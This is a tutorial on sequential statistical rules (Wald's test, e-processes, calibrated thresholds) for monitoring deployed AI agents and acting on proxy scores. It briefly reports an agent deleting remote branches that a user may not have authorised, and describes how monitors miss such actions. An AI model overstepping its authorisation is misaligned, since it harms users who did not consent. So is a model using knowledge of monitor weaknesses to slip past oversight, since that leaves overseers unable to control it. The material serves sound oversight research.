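# Sequential decision rules for acting on proxy measurements of deployed AI behaviour

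## What is a sequential decision rule, and when is a measurement only a proxy?

A sequential decision rule is a procedure for deciding, after each new measurement, whether to continue or to act, using only the measurements taken so far. Statisticians developed the theory during the Second World War for industrial quality control, where an inspector who tests items one at a time can often pass or reject a batch long before testing every item. Wald (1945), in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*, defined a sequential test as a procedure for choosing, at every stage, whether to accept the hypothesis, reject it, or make one more observation. Medical researchers later adopted the idea for clinical trials so that they could end a trial early once the data were conclusive.

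Monitors of AI systems follow rules of the same kind. An AI agent is a language model that works on a task through a series of actions, such as running commands or editing files, and reads the result of each action before choosing the next. Agents now run for hundreds of steps with little or no human supervision (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026, *Learn then Bet*). The usual safeguards are a cap on the number of turns or a filter that reacts to certain keywords, and both are crude. A turn cap is already a sequential decision rule, but it considers only the run's length. It can cut off a run that would have succeeded, and it lets one that will fail continue until the cap. More careful rules score the agent's work at every step and act on the scores.

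However, the score rarely measures what the operator cares about. For example, the operator may want to know whether the finished code will work or whether the user agreed to a deletion, but the monitor provides only another model's estimate. The target behaviour is the behaviour or outcome that matters, and a proxy is the measurable quantity used in its place. A rule can be right about the proxy but wrong about the target behaviour, so an operator who intervenes on its alarms needs to know how often that happens.

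### The four parts of a monitor

*E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2025) monitors agents with a verifier, a second model that rates the agent's work after every action. Each rating is a score. An evidence statistic combines all the scores so far into a single number. In *E-valuator*, this number estimates a likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable these scores would be in a run that ends in a wrong answer than in a run that ends in a right one. The stopping rule raises an alarm the first time the number exceeds a cut-off. The intervention is the action taken after the alarm, which in the paper's token-saving experiments is ending the run.

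Xie (2026), in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, writes the general form in one line:

τ = the smallest t for which Wₜ(Z₁, …, Zₜ) > b

The Z's are the scores, W is the evidence statistic, b is the cut-off and τ is the time of the alarm. As the brackets show, W at step t can depend only on the scores up to t. A gambler can follow the rule "leave once I have doubled my money" but not "leave at the peak of my luck", because identifying the peak requires knowing how the rest of the evening would go. Similarly, Chen and colleagues define the need for intervention from the complete trajectory, meaning the whole sequence of steps the agent would have taken if left alone, but the decision at step t can use only the history up to t.

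Monitors with little else in common share the same four parts. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) tests about the simplest design possible, one fixed threshold on the raw score. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes how the AI company Anthropic uses a count of refusals in its coding agent, Claude Code.

| Monitor | Score | Evidence statistic | Stopping rule | Intervention |
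|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sadhuka and colleagues | Verifier's rating after each action | Estimated likelihood ratio over all ratings so far | Ratio exceeds a cut-off | End the run |
| Schirmer and colleagues | Verifier's probability that the output is safe | The latest score itself | Score falls below a fixed threshold | Halt, ask a stronger verifier, or call in a human |
| Chen and colleagues | 1 if a warning pattern appears at this step (for example, a repeated action that fails), otherwise 0 | A product that grows with each 1 and shrinks with each 0 | Product reaches a preset level | Stop, upgrade or assist the run |
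| Anthropic | Classifier's verdict on each action: allow or block | Count of blocked actions | 3 in a row, or 20 in total | Stop the agent and hand over to the user |

Keeping the parts separate makes it possible to tell which one an improvement came from. A better verifier tends to raise the share of failing runs that a rule catches, even if the rule stays the same. Schirmer and colleagues therefore gave all the rules they compared the same scores and the same past cases to learn from, so that any difference in the results came from the rules. The separation also makes clear that a statistical guarantee covers how often the alarm sounds, but not the choice between halting a run and calling a human.

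In Claude Code, each blocked action is itself a small intervention, because the agent receives the refusal with an instruction to look for a safer path. The next verdict therefore concerns an agent that has just received a warning, and the number of refusals partly reflects how the agent responds to earlier ones.

### Counting errors

Before anyone can count errors they have to fix the alarm unit: the task, session or trajectory over which false alarms count. A false alarm is an alarm on an acceptable unit, and a missed detection is an unacceptable unit that passes without one. The usual rates follow from these:

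- false-alarm rate = the probability that the rule *ever* raises an alarm, given that the unit is acceptable
- power = the probability that the rule ever raises an alarm, given that the unit is unacceptable
- missed-detection rate = 1 − power

Suppose a monitor checks 200 sessions, of which 150 are acceptable and 50 are not. It raises an alarm in 12 of the acceptable sessions and 30 of the unacceptable ones. Its false-alarm rate is 12/150, or 8%, and its power is 30/50, or 60%. The share of its alarms that are false is 12/42, or 29%, though people often mistake the 8% for this share.

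The word "ever" matters because a long unit gives the rule many chances to make a mistake. Anthropic ran its classifier on 10,000 real tool calls (the commands and requests an agent issues to other software), and it blocked 0.4% of the harmless ones. If a session contained 200 such calls and the errors were independent, about 55% of entirely harmless sessions would include at least one wrongful block. An error rate is therefore hard to interpret without its unit. Sequential tests exist largely to limit the error rate over the whole unit while the rule checks at every step.

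Detection delay is how long after a problem begins, or how far into a trajectory, the alarm comes. Schirmer and colleagues measure it as the fraction of the trajectory elapsed, so an alarm at step 6 of 12 has a delay of 0.5, and they average over only the unacceptable trajectories that the rule caught. A rule that caught only blatant failures, all at the first step, would therefore have a short average delay but poor power, which is a reason to read the two figures together.

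To set a cut-off with a known error rate, the operator needs a calibration set, which is a collection of past cases labelled as acceptable or not. These should come from the same source as the cases the rule will be applied to. Sadhuka and colleagues used a few hundred cases, so the set need not be very large.

### Two time scales, two reasons to stop

A trajectory ends after a limited number of steps, and someone can then, in principle, check how it turned out. An operator also watches the system on a longer scale, over weeks of sessions. Each session, which was a whole alarm unit on the short scale, is now a single measurement. Xie describes the operator as now asking whether the system's behaviour has changed, instead of whether a particular answer is good. The behaviour may change because the developer updates the model, different users arrive, the system draws on new documents, or somebody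 has begun to attack it.

On the long scale, delay is measured from the moment of change, which nobody observes directly. An alarm about the stream may lead the operator to audit or recalibrate the system, switch to a fallback, or suspend a feature for everyone, whereas an alarm within a trajectory typically halts or redirects only that run.

Rules also differ in their reason for stopping, and much of the technical literature is about saving effort. *Conformal Thinking* (Wang, Suresh and colleagues, 2026) studies models that write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. Its rule sets two thresholds on the model's confidence. The model stops and answers when its confidence passes the upper threshold. The lower threshold ends the attempt if confidence is not rising fast enough to make a correct answer likely. This saves computing, but the model may give a wrong answer too soon or give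 up on a problem it could have solved. Sadhuka and colleagues report a similar trade-off. On one dataset, their rule kept up to 90% of an agent's original accuracy while using 80% of the tokens, the fragments of text used to measure a model's work.

Rules meant to prevent harm can use the same mathematics as rules meant to save tokens, but the effects of a late alarm differ. A late alarm wastes tokens when the aim is to save them, whereas an alarm that comes one step after an agent has deleted a colleague's files can only help with the clean-up. Ending a run always saves the remaining tokens, but whether it reduces harm depends on the state in which the agent leaves things.

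### What makes a measurement a proxy

Whether a measurement is a proxy depends on what its user wants to know. Blood pressure is a direct measurement if a doctor wants to know the patient's blood pressure, but a proxy if the doctor wants to know the risk of a stroke. Medicine has settled terms for proxies. The FDA-NIH Biomarker Working Group's *BEST (Biomarkers, EndpointS, and other Tools) Resource* (2016) defines a surrogate endpoint as a measurement that trials use in place of the outcome that matters to patients, such as living longer, feeling better or coping better with daily life. It does not measure that benefit itself, but researchers have scientific evidence for expecting it to predict the benefit. The group grades surrogates by that evidence, from "candidate" through "reasonably likely" to "validated". AI monitoring has no comparable scale in common use, but the definition carries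 over well. A proxy is a measurement plus a claim about how it relates to the target behaviour, and that claim needs its own support.

A process reward model is trained to rate individual steps of reasoning. In experiments on mathematics problems, Schirmer and colleagues used the probability from such a model at each step as the score. The target behaviour was a correct final answer, which they checked afterwards by having another model compare the answer with the reference solution. A sound early step is evidence that the final answer will be correct, but a later step may still contain a mistake.

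For harmful text, the same researchers used Llama Guard, a safeguard classifier that labels text as safe or unsafe. At each turn of a conversation between a language model and people trying to provoke it, they recorded the classifier's probability that the exchange so far was safe. The labels for the conversations came from ratings of whether each attack had succeeded. The probability that a passage looks safe is related to whether the attacker got what he wanted, but the two are different measures.

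The classifier in Claude Code judges whether the user authorised an action. It cannot observe consent directly and must infer it from the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. In one of Anthropic's examples, a user asked the agent to "clean up old branches" and the agent started deleting branches on the remote server, though the user may have meant only the local copies. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had correctly identified the danger but treated an approving remark as permission for more than it covered. This kind of check is becoming routine. An October 2026 update to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced it as the default for new sessions in most Claude apps on the Pro, Max and Team plans.

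Social scientists have long worked with quantities they cannot observe. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) gives the example of socioeconomic status, for which income is the simplest proxy. Income may be a poor guide to status, and the income figure may itself be wrong. The second problem arose in the British benefits system, which counted wages over a rolling month, so someone paid on 30 March and again on 29 April could appear to have earned double their salary.

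Jacobs and Wallach also distinguish errors that average out from errors that do not. The average of many measurements of a person's height with an unbiased ruler approaches the true height. Heights collected from dating profiles remain too high on average, however many are collected, because people exaggerate, and men do so more often and by more than women. Likewise, a monitor that takes thousands of scores reduces random error but leaves a consistent bias unchanged.

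A proxy that gives steady readings may still measure the wrong thing. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) draws this distinction with two terms from measurement theory, reliability, which is how consistent a measure is under the same conditions, and construct validity, which is how well it captures what it is meant to measure. An agent can complete a task while breaking the operator's policy, so a good proxy for task completion may be a bad proxy for policy compliance. Researchers had nonetheless treated automatic task scores, the verdicts of judge models and checks of an agent's logged actions as interchangeable proxies for a single "success".

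### A running example

The later arithmetic uses an invented case in which an assistant handles a long stream of sessions. A session is bad if the assistant takes at least one unauthorised action in it, and good otherwise. The operator considers the assistant acceptable if 1% of its sessions are bad and unacceptable if 5% are.

The operator cannot observe which sessions are bad, so a judge model reads each finished session and may flag it. It flags 80% of the bad sessions and 4% of the good ones, and these rates hold whether or not the assistant is acceptable. Each flag is a score for one session. The rule uses many flags from a long stretch of sessions to decide whether to raise an alarm about the assistant.

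If p is the share of bad sessions, the share that the judge flags is 0.80 × p + 0.04 × (1 − p). This gives:

- acceptable assistant: 0.80 × 0.01 + 0.04 × 0.99 = 4.76% of sessions flagged
- unacceptable assistant: 0.80 × 0.05 + 0.04 × 0.95 = 7.8% of sessions flagged

The rule's only input is the flags, so it has to distinguish a stream with 4.76% of sessions flagged from one with 7.8% flagged.

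## How can evidence be checked repeatedly without multiplying false alarms?

### Why repeated checks go wrong

As in the session of 200 tool calls, false alarms add up when a monitor checks at every step. Suppose each check raises a false alarm 5% of the time and the errors are independent. Ten checks all stay silent with probability 0.95¹⁰, or 59.9%, so the probability of at least one false alarm is 40.1%. With n checks and a false-alarm rate of p per check,

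false-alarm rate for the whole unit = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, applied this formula to monitors of AI agents. If each check has a 5% false-alarm rate, five checks have a combined rate of 22.6% and twenty have 64.2%. Without independence, the combined rate can lie anywhere between p and n × p. For ten checks, that range runs from 5%, if their false alarms always coincide, to 50%, if they never do. Gao points out that collecting more data on single checks therefore cannot determine the rate for the unit.

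The formula suits checks on separate material, such as ten unrelated actions. But if an operator tests an assistant after 90 sessions and again after 100, the second test includes all 90 sessions from the first. When each look adds an equal batch of data, the correlation between the results at look j and a later look k is √(j/k) (DeMets and Lan, 1994, *Interim Analysis*). For looks nine and ten, that is 0.95. If the ninth look was unremarkable, the tenth probably will be too, so each extra look adds less risk of a false alarm than a check on separate data would.

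In 1969 Armitage, McPherson and Rowe set out to calculate how fast the risk of a false alarm grows with repeated testing, and whether the increase becomes noticeable only after a very large number of tests. Klim McPherson later showed that only ten unadjusted looks at accumulating data raise a 5% error rate to nearly 20%, according to the James Lind Library's *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis*. Ten independent checks would raise it about twice as high. To keep the overall rate at 5%, he found, each look needs a significance level of 1.07%, whereas ten independent checks would need 0.51% each.

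Someone who keeps testing at the same significance level will eventually get a significant result even if nothing is wrong, which statisticians call "sampling to a foregone conclusion". Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues (2022), in *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference*, trace the warning to the 1940s and note that it had little effect. In an anonymous survey of over 2,000 psychologists, 56% admitted to checking whether their results were significant before deciding whether to collect more data.

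### A few planned looks

Clinical trials use group-sequential boundaries, which are stricter cut-offs for a small number of planned looks at the data. In a trial, the null hypothesis, which the test tries to reject, is usually that two treatments work equally well. In monitoring, it is that the system is acceptable. The test statistic measures how many standard errors the data lie from what the null hypothesis predicts. A single test at the 5% level rejects the null hypothesis if the statistic exceeds 1.96. For five looks, Stuart Pocock's boundary requires 2.41 at every look. Peter O'Brien and Thomas Fleming's boundary starts at 4.56 and falls to 2.04 at the last look, so an early result must be extreme to stop the trial.

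DeMets and Lan describe the use of the O'Brien–Fleming boundary in the Beta-Blocker Heart Attack Trial, which randomised 3,837 patients. The safety board planned seven looks at the data and stopped the trial at the sixth, almost a year early, when the test statistic reached 2.82 against a cut-off of 2.23. The method assumed equal amounts of new data between looks, but the board had met on calendar dates. This led Lan and DeMets to develop alpha spending, in which a curve fixed in advance sets how much of the 5% false-alarm rate the trial may use up by the time a given fraction of the data has arrived. The board can then change the number and timing of its looks.

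Using the curve still requires an estimate of the total amount of data, which is hard to give for a deployed assistant because it has no final session. Such plans proved hard to follow even in medicine. In *The evolution of ways of deciding when clinical trials should stop recruiting*, Armitage (2013) recalls that he did not try to apply a strict sequential plan on most of the monitoring committees he served on in the 1980s, largely because nobody could predict when the analyses would take place.

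### Wald's test

Wald's sequential probability ratio test allows a look after every observation. It compares two hypotheses, each of which assigns a definite probability to every possible observation. Let f₀(x) be the probability of observation x if the system is acceptable and f₁(x) its probability if the system is unacceptable. For independent observations, the likelihood ratio after n of them is the product of the separate ratios, and taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

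log Λₙ = log[f₁(x₁)/f₀(x₁)] + … + log[f₁(xₙ)/f₀(xₙ)]

Each observation raises the total Λₙ if it is more probable under the unacceptable hypothesis than under the acceptable one, and lowers it if it is less probable. The rule raises an alarm as soon as Λₙ reaches an upper boundary A, accepts the system as soon as it falls to a lower boundary B, and otherwise takes another observation.

The boundaries limit the errors for a simple reason. Consider every sequence of observations that ends in an alarm. At the moment of the alarm the likelihood ratio is at least A, so each of these sequences is at least A times as probable under the unacceptable hypothesis as under the acceptable one. Adding them all up gives

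power ≥ A × false-alarm rate

Since power cannot exceed 1, the false-alarm rate is at most 1/A. By the same argument at the lower boundary, the missed-detection rate is at most B times the probability of correctly accepting an acceptable system. Both bounds hold however many times the operator checks the evidence, because each sequence counts only once, at the point where it ends.

Now let α be the false-alarm rate the operator will tolerate and β the missed-detection rate. Wald treated the two inequalities as equalities and solved them:

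A = (1 − β)/α and B = β/(1 − α)

This is an approximation because the ratio usually jumps past a boundary instead of landing on it, but the true rates can exceed their targets only slightly. With α = 0.05 and β = 0.10, the inequalities guarantee a false-alarm rate below 5.6% and a missed-detection rate below 10.6%.

### The test on the running example

Suppose for now that the operator can see which sessions are bad. The acceptable assistant has 1% bad sessions and the unacceptable one has 5%. With α = 0.05 and β = 0.10, A is 18 and B is 0.105, so the boundaries on the log scale are 2.89 and −2.25. The steps are:

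- bad session: log(0.05/0.01) = log 5 = +1.61
- good session: log(0.95/0.99) = −0.041

A bad session is five times as probable under the unacceptable hypothesis as under the acceptable one, while a good session is almost equally probable under both, so it takes 39 good sessions to offset the evidence from one bad session.

| Sessions so far | Log likelihood ratio | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 2 bad, no good | 3.22 | Alarm |
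| 2 bad, 7 good, the last one bad | 2.93 | Alarm |
| 2 bad, 8 good, the last one bad | 2.889 | Continue (just below 2.890) |
| 3 bad, 46 good, the last one bad | 2.93 | Alarm, if the test is still running |
| No bad, 55 good | −2.27 | Accept |
| 1 bad, 94 good | −2.27 | Accept, if the test is still running |

A single bad session never triggers an alarm, however early it occurs, but two do if the second occurs by session 9. The test accepts the assistant if the first 55 sessions are all good. This happens 58% of the time for an acceptable assistant and 6% of the time for an unacceptable one, so these acceptances account for more than half of the 10% missed-detection rate the test allows.

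The average length of the test follows from Wald's identity. For independent observations with the same distribution, the expected total when the test stops equals the expected number of observations multiplied by the average step. If the bad rate is 5%, the average step is

0.05 × 1.609 − 0.95 × 0.0412 = 0.0413

The test ends near 2.89 about 90% of the time and near −2.25 about 10% of the time, so the expected total is

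0.90 × 2.89 + 0.10 × (−2.25) = 2.38

Dividing 2.38 by 0.0413 gives about 58 sessions. The same calculation for a bad rate of 1% gives about 81.

Both figures ignore overshoot, the amount by which the total passes a boundary. A bad session adds 1.61 at once, so overshoot matters here. An exact count over the possible sequences gives averages of about 71 and 85 sessions, with a false-alarm rate of about 3% and a missed-detection rate of about 10%. Overshoot lengthens the test but lowers the false-alarm rate below what the operator asked for.

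A fixed-size test needs 132 sessions to meet the same two targets, and it raises an alarm if four or more are bad. On average, the sequential test needs 46% fewer sessions if the assistant is unacceptable and 36% fewer if it is acceptable, though an individual run can last longer than 132 sessions. The sequential test tends to be slow when about 2.5% of sessions are bad, because the upward and downward steps then balance and the total doesn't drift towards either boundary.

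### In what sense is Wald's test the best?

Wald and Wolfowitz (1948), in *Optimum Character of the Sequential Probability Ratio Test*, proved that the sequential probability ratio test needs no more observations on average than any other test with error rates at least as low, whether the null hypothesis or the alternative is true. The operator therefore does not have to trade speed in one case for speed in the other.

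The theorem assumes that the observations are independent and share a common distribution, which is known in advance to be one of two specified distributions (Skibinsky, 1963, *Notes on the Optimum Character of the Sequential Probability Ratio Test*). In the running example, the bad rate must be exactly 1% or exactly 5%, so the theorem does not apply if the rate is 2.5%. It also does not apply if one user's difficult project produces a cluster of bad sessions, or if the assistant starts out acceptable and gets worse later. The last case calls for a rule that detects a change at an unknown time.

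Scores within a single trajectory fit the assumptions even less well. An agent that misreads its task at step 3 will probably receive low scores at steps 4 and 5 for the same reason. The operator can still use a likelihood ratio by replacing each probability with the probability of the new score given the earlier ones, and the argument that bounds the errors still works. However, the optimality theorem no longer applies, and someone has to supply those conditional probabilities.

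### Evidence as winnings

Wald's guarantee also depends on following the plan. If the operator has to report after session 20, when two sessions have been bad and the likelihood ratio is about 12, the test has not yet reached a decision. If the test accepts the assistant at session 55 but an executive asks for another month of monitoring, the stated error rates don't cover a decision made after that month, because they assume the test stopped at session 55.

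An e-process removes the need for a plan. Ramdas and colleagues explain it through a gambler who starts with 1 unit of money and bets against the null hypothesis. Before each observation, she buys a ticket whose payoff depends on that observation. The price equals the expected payoff if the null hypothesis is true, so she cannot expect to make money unless the hypothesis is false. She may never go into debt. Her wealth at any time measures the evidence against the null hypothesis.

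In the running example, the null hypothesis is a bad rate of 1%. Let the ticket pay 5 units after a bad session and 0.95/0.99, or about 0.96, after a good one. Its expected payoff under the null hypothesis is

0.01 × 5 + 0.99 × 0.96 = 1

so a fair price is 1 unit. If the gambler puts all her money on this ticket every time, a bad session multiplies her wealth by 5 and a good one multiplies it by 0.96. These are the factors in Wald's likelihood ratio, so her wealth *is* the likelihood ratio. The choice of ticket is also a good one. When the two hypotheses are fully specified, betting the likelihood ratio makes the expected logarithm of wealth grow as fast as possible if the alternative is true.

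An e-process is any non-negative running quantity whose expected value under the null hypothesis is at most 1, no matter when one stops. It does not have to be a likelihood ratio. The product in Chen and colleagues' monitor has the same multiplicative form.

### Ville's inequality

In 1939 the mathematician Jean Ville proved that a gambler in such a game is unlikely ever to become rich. If the null hypothesis is true,

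probability that wealth ever reaches 1/α ≤ α

For α = 0.05, the probability of ever turning 1 unit into 20 is at most 5%. An operator who raises an alarm when the wealth first reaches 20 therefore has a false-alarm rate of at most 5%, whether she checks once a month or after every session.

To prove the bound, suppose the gambler stops when her wealth first reaches 20, or after N rounds if it hasn't. Her final wealth is her starting unit plus the gains and losses from the rounds she played. Whether she plays a given round depends only on earlier rounds, and every round is fair given what came before, so each gain or loss has an expected value of zero. Her expected final wealth is therefore 1. Let π be the probability that she reaches 20. The outcomes in which she does contribute at least 20 × π to the expected value, and the others contribute at least zero. So 20 × π ≤ 1, and π is at most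 5%. This holds however large N is, so the bound also covers monitoring that never ends.

Extra checks do no harm because the gambler has one stake for the whole game, and the limit applies to the highest wealth she ever reaches. Checking less often can only cause the operator to miss a peak. In the independent-check calculation, by contrast, each new check brought another 5% chance of a false alarm.

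The guarantee covers a single alarm unit. If an operator runs a separate game for each of 100 acceptable assistants, an average of up to five may raise a false alarm.

### What an e-process adds

The main benefit is that the operator can choose when to stop. They can stop because the budget has run out, extend the monitoring because the result looks interesting, or change the bets for future sessions based on past ones. The guarantee holds for an alarm raised at a peak in wealth, even if wealth later falls. The operator may also report 1 divided by the highest wealth so far, which Ramdas and colleagues show is a valid p-value at any time. A peak of 12, for example, gives p = 0.083.

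Wald's original test ends by either rejecting or accepting the null hypothesis, but an e-process with one cut-off never accepts it. Acceptance may be unnecessary when monitoring a deployed assistant, because the assistant stays in service unless there is an alarm. If the assistant is unacceptable in the specified sense, the wealth will eventually reach the cut-off of 20.

A second advantage is that the same bets work for composite hypotheses, which contain many possible values instead of one. Here, the operator would accept any bad rate up to 1%. At a true rate p, the ticket's expected payoff is about 0.96 + 4.04 × p, which is below 1 whenever p is below 1%. The game is therefore fair to the gambler at 1% and unfavourable at lower rates, so the 5% limit holds for every acceptable rate.

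When a range of rates is *unacceptable*, tickets designed for a rate of 5% may earn money slowly if the true rate is 3%. The gambler can instead divide her stake among several strategies, for example a third each on 3%, 5% and 20%. Her total wealth is still an e-process. If one strategy multiplies its share by 60, her total reaches 20 times her original stake even if the other two lose everything.

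Alternatively, she can estimate the bad rate from the sessions so far and bet on the estimate. Ramdas and colleagues warn against using the unadjusted estimate. If every session so far has been good, that estimate is zero, and a gambler who believed it would stake everything on the next session being good. A single bad session would then reduce her wealth to zero, and no later evidence could restore it. The usual remedy is to keep the estimate slightly above zero.

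Some null hypotheses cover so many possibilities that no single game offers a profitable bet against all of them. The gambler can then play a separate game against each possibility at once and report her lowest winnings. This minimum is still an e-process.

### The cost in power

Ville's bound has to hold for every horizon, so it is usually too cautious for any particular one. In *The Exact Ville Identity with Applications to E-Values*, de la Peña, Lv and colleagues (2026) calculate how far the real false-alarm rate falls below the bound. One of their examples uses the likelihood ratio to test a null hypothesis that a coin lands heads 50% of the time against an alternative of 60%, over up to 150 tosses. With a cut-off of 20, the real false-alarm rate is 2.95%, compared with Ville's bound of 5%, and the power is 64%.

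The rest of the allowance is easy to trace. The gambler's expected wealth when she stops is 1, and it divides into three parts:

1 = 20 × 0.0295 + 0.050 + 0.361

The first part comes from outcomes that reach 20, counted as if they landed exactly on it. The second is overshoot. The third is the money still held in games that have not reached 20 by toss 150. This third part also equals the probability of missing the biased coin, because weighting each sequence by its likelihood ratio turns its probability under the null hypothesis into its probability under the alternative. (Games that are unfavourable under the null hypothesis have a fourth part, the money that the gambler expects to lose along the way.)

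An operator who commits to 150 tosses can use a lower cut-off. De la Peña and colleagues found that a cut-off of 13.15 brings the false-alarm rate to 4.99% and raises the power by about seven percentage points, to 71%. However, the 5% guarantee no longer holds if the operator continues past toss 150.

The cut-off can sometimes be lowered without accepting a time limit. In another of their examples, which uses waiting times with a known distribution, a cut-off of 16 has a false-alarm rate of exactly 5% even if monitoring never ends. When the alternative is true, it reduces the average number of observations from 121 to 113 compared with a cut-off of 20. Unlike the cut-off of 20, however, a lower cut-off requires an exact calculation of the false-alarm rate under the null hypothesis, and if that hypothesis is composite, the cut-off has to work for every member.

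Randomizing the decision can also recover some power. *Randomized and Exchangeable Improvements of Markov's, Chebyshev's and Chernoff's Inequalities* (2023) gives a rule for when testing stops before the wealth reaches 20, which compares the wealth with a cut-off drawn at random between 0 and 20. An operator who stops with a wealth of 10 then has an even chance of rejecting the null hypothesis. The false-alarm rate stays within 5%, but two operators with identical data may reach different verdicts, which could make a suspension awkward to explain to the product's team.

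*Bayes, E-values, and Testing* (Polson, Sokolov and Zantedeschi, 2026) approximates the expected time to an alarm as the logarithm of the cut-off divided by the average step. In the running example, at a bad rate of 5%, this is 3.00/0.0413, or about 73 sessions, compared with 58 for Wald's test. Most of the difference arises because Wald's test has a lower boundary, so it stops early in the 10% of cases where it wrongly accepts the assistant. The e-process has no lower boundary and continues until it raises the alarm.

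These calculations assume good bets, but Ville's inequality holds whether or not the bets are good. If a gambler never bets, her wealth stays at 1, which is a valid e-process that has a false-alarm rate of zero but never detects anything.

### Does the stopping plan matter at all?

Some statisticians have objected that correcting for repeated checks is unnecessary. Frank Anscombe, reviewing Armitage's book on sequential trials in 1963, called sequential analysis "a hoax", as an interviewer later reminded Armitage. Anscombe made the Bayesian argument that what the data mean should depend on what the experimenter observed, not on what might have been observed had events gone differently. On this view, an experimenter is free to change the stopping rule halfway through.

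The likelihood ratio supports part of this argument, because two bad and seven good sessions give a ratio of 18.7 whether or not the operator planned to stop at session 9. Polson and colleagues show how a Bayesian would act on this ratio. If nine in ten such assistants are acceptable, and a false alarm is as bad as a missed detection, the operator should reject the null hypothesis once the ratio reaches 9. The cut-off of 20 limits false alarms, but Ville's inequality doesn't show that it is the best cut-off given how bad each kind of error is.

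The disagreement is over whether anyone can supply the starting probabilities. Armitage replied that he was not convinced it would help to make researchers put numbers on vague prior beliefs. Ramdas and colleagues add that peeking is harmless if the prior reflects beliefs actually held before seeing the data, but can cause serious problems with the default priors people often use. The operator of a newly released assistant has little basis for saying how many such assistants are acceptable. Controlling the false-alarm rate does not require that number, and with an e-process it does not require the stopping plan that Anscombe disliked either.

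This method requires correct odds. Suppose the operator would accept an assistant with 2% bad sessions, but has priced the tickets for a limit of 1%. The expected payoff is then 1.04 instead of 1, so the gambler can expect to gain even though nothing is wrong. More than one in four such assistants would eventually trigger an alarm. In the running example, the rates that determine the odds are given. For a verifier's ratings, nobody knows in advance how often an acceptable run will receive a 0.3, so the operator has to learn this from past cases, either to estimate the likelihood ratio or to set a cut-off on the rating.

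## How is a fixed threshold set?

The simplest way to learn from past cases is to set a cut-off on the score itself. Schirmer and colleagues study a rule that raises an alarm at the first step whose score falls below a fixed cut-off λ. A low score means the work is probably wrong or unsafe.

Suppose a trajectory receives scores of 0.91, 0.84, 0.62 and 0.88. A cut-off of 0.90 raises the alarm at step 2, a cut-off of 0.70 raises it at step 3, and a cut-off of 0.60 never does. Whether an alarm ever comes depends only on the lowest score, 0.62, which is the most suspicious one. The other scores can affect only its timing. This gives

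false-alarm rate at cut-off λ = share of acceptable trajectories whose lowest score is below λ

The operator can therefore reduce each calibration run to its lowest score and ignore how the scores within the run depend on each other. The repeated checks need no separate correction, because the lowest score already reflects all of them. The rate depends on run length, so the calibration runs should be about as long as the runs the rule will monitor.

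The remaining choice is how many acceptable calibration trajectories may fall below the cut-off. Allowing 5% of them, to match a 5% false-alarm budget, can produce a cut-off that exceeds the budget. Tong, Feng and Li (2016), in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*, set cut-offs this way on 1,000 simulated data sets, each with about 500 acceptable cases. Only about half of the cut-offs had a true false-alarm rate below 5%. The rest exceeded it because of chance variation in the sample.

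### Keeping the rate on average

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, add a small correction. Given n acceptable calibration trajectories, the operator takes the highest cut-off for which

(false alarms among them + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ budget

The added 1 counts the next, unseen trajectory as a false alarm. With 99 trajectories and a 5% budget, the left side is 5/100 for four false alarms and 6/100 for five, so the method allows four. The cut-off is the fifth-smallest of the 99 trajectories' lowest scores.

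The proof requires the new trajectory to be exchangeable with the 99 calibration trajectories, meaning that every ordering of the 100 is equally probable. The new trajectory is therefore equally likely to take any of the 100 places. It causes an alarm only if it is among the five lowest, so the probability of an alarm is 5%, or slightly less if there are ties. Without the correction, an operator with 100 calibration trajectories would allow five false alarms among them, and the next acceptable trajectory would cause one with probability 6/101, or 5.9%.

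The method works for other kinds of error too, as long as moving the cut-off in one direction can never make the error worse. False alarms meet this condition because lowering the cut-off can only remove them, but the share of alarms that are false can go up or down as the cut-off moves. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that the method can fail without this condition by constructing an error that comes close to its maximum value whatever target the user sets. An operator who wants at most one alarm in ten to be false therefore cannot simply put that target into the formula.

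The 5% is also an average over all the calibration sets the operator could have collected. As *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) points out, any single set gives a rate that differs somewhat from the target. Let c be the cut-off whose true false-alarm rate is exactly 5%. The operator's cut-off is higher than c, giving a false-alarm rate above 5%, if at most four of the 99 calibration trajectories fall below c. Each does so with probability 5%, so the binomial distribution gives a 44% chance of four or fewer. In one calibration set out of 20, the true rate is above 9%.

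An operator usually calibrates once and then uses the same cut-off for months, so an average over calibration sets the operator never collected may not be very reassuring. The same introduction suggests that about 1,000 cases are enough for most purposes. With that many, the true rate usually lies between about 3.7% and 6.4%.

### Keeping the rate for nearly every calibration set

Schirmer and colleagues take their second calibration method from *Distribution-Free, Risk-Controlling Prediction Sets* (Bates, Angelopoulos and colleagues, 2021). Here the operator also chooses δ, the share of calibration sets for which the cut-off may be too lenient. With δ at 5%, the operator can be 95% confident that the true false-alarm rate is within the budget.

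The method has two steps. For each possible cut-off, the operator computes an upper confidence bound, which is the highest true rate that would still produce so few false alarms with probability δ or more. Then the operator takes the highest cut-off whose bound is within the budget. With 99 acceptable trajectories, the exact binomial calculation gives:

| False alarms among the 99 | Chance of so few if the true rate is 5% | Upper bound on the true rate |
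|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.6% | 3.0% |
| 1 | 3.9% | 4.7% |
| 2 | 12.2% | 6.2% |

The method therefore allows one false alarm, while conformal risk control allows four. Two would be too many, because a rule with a true false-alarm rate of 5% would produce two or fewer in about one set out of eight.

The operator can safely try thousands of cut-offs in the second step, even though repeated testing usually inflates false alarms, because the true rate rises steadily with the cut-off. The operator can choose a cut-off above c only if the bound at c was wrong, which happens in at most 5% of calibration sets.

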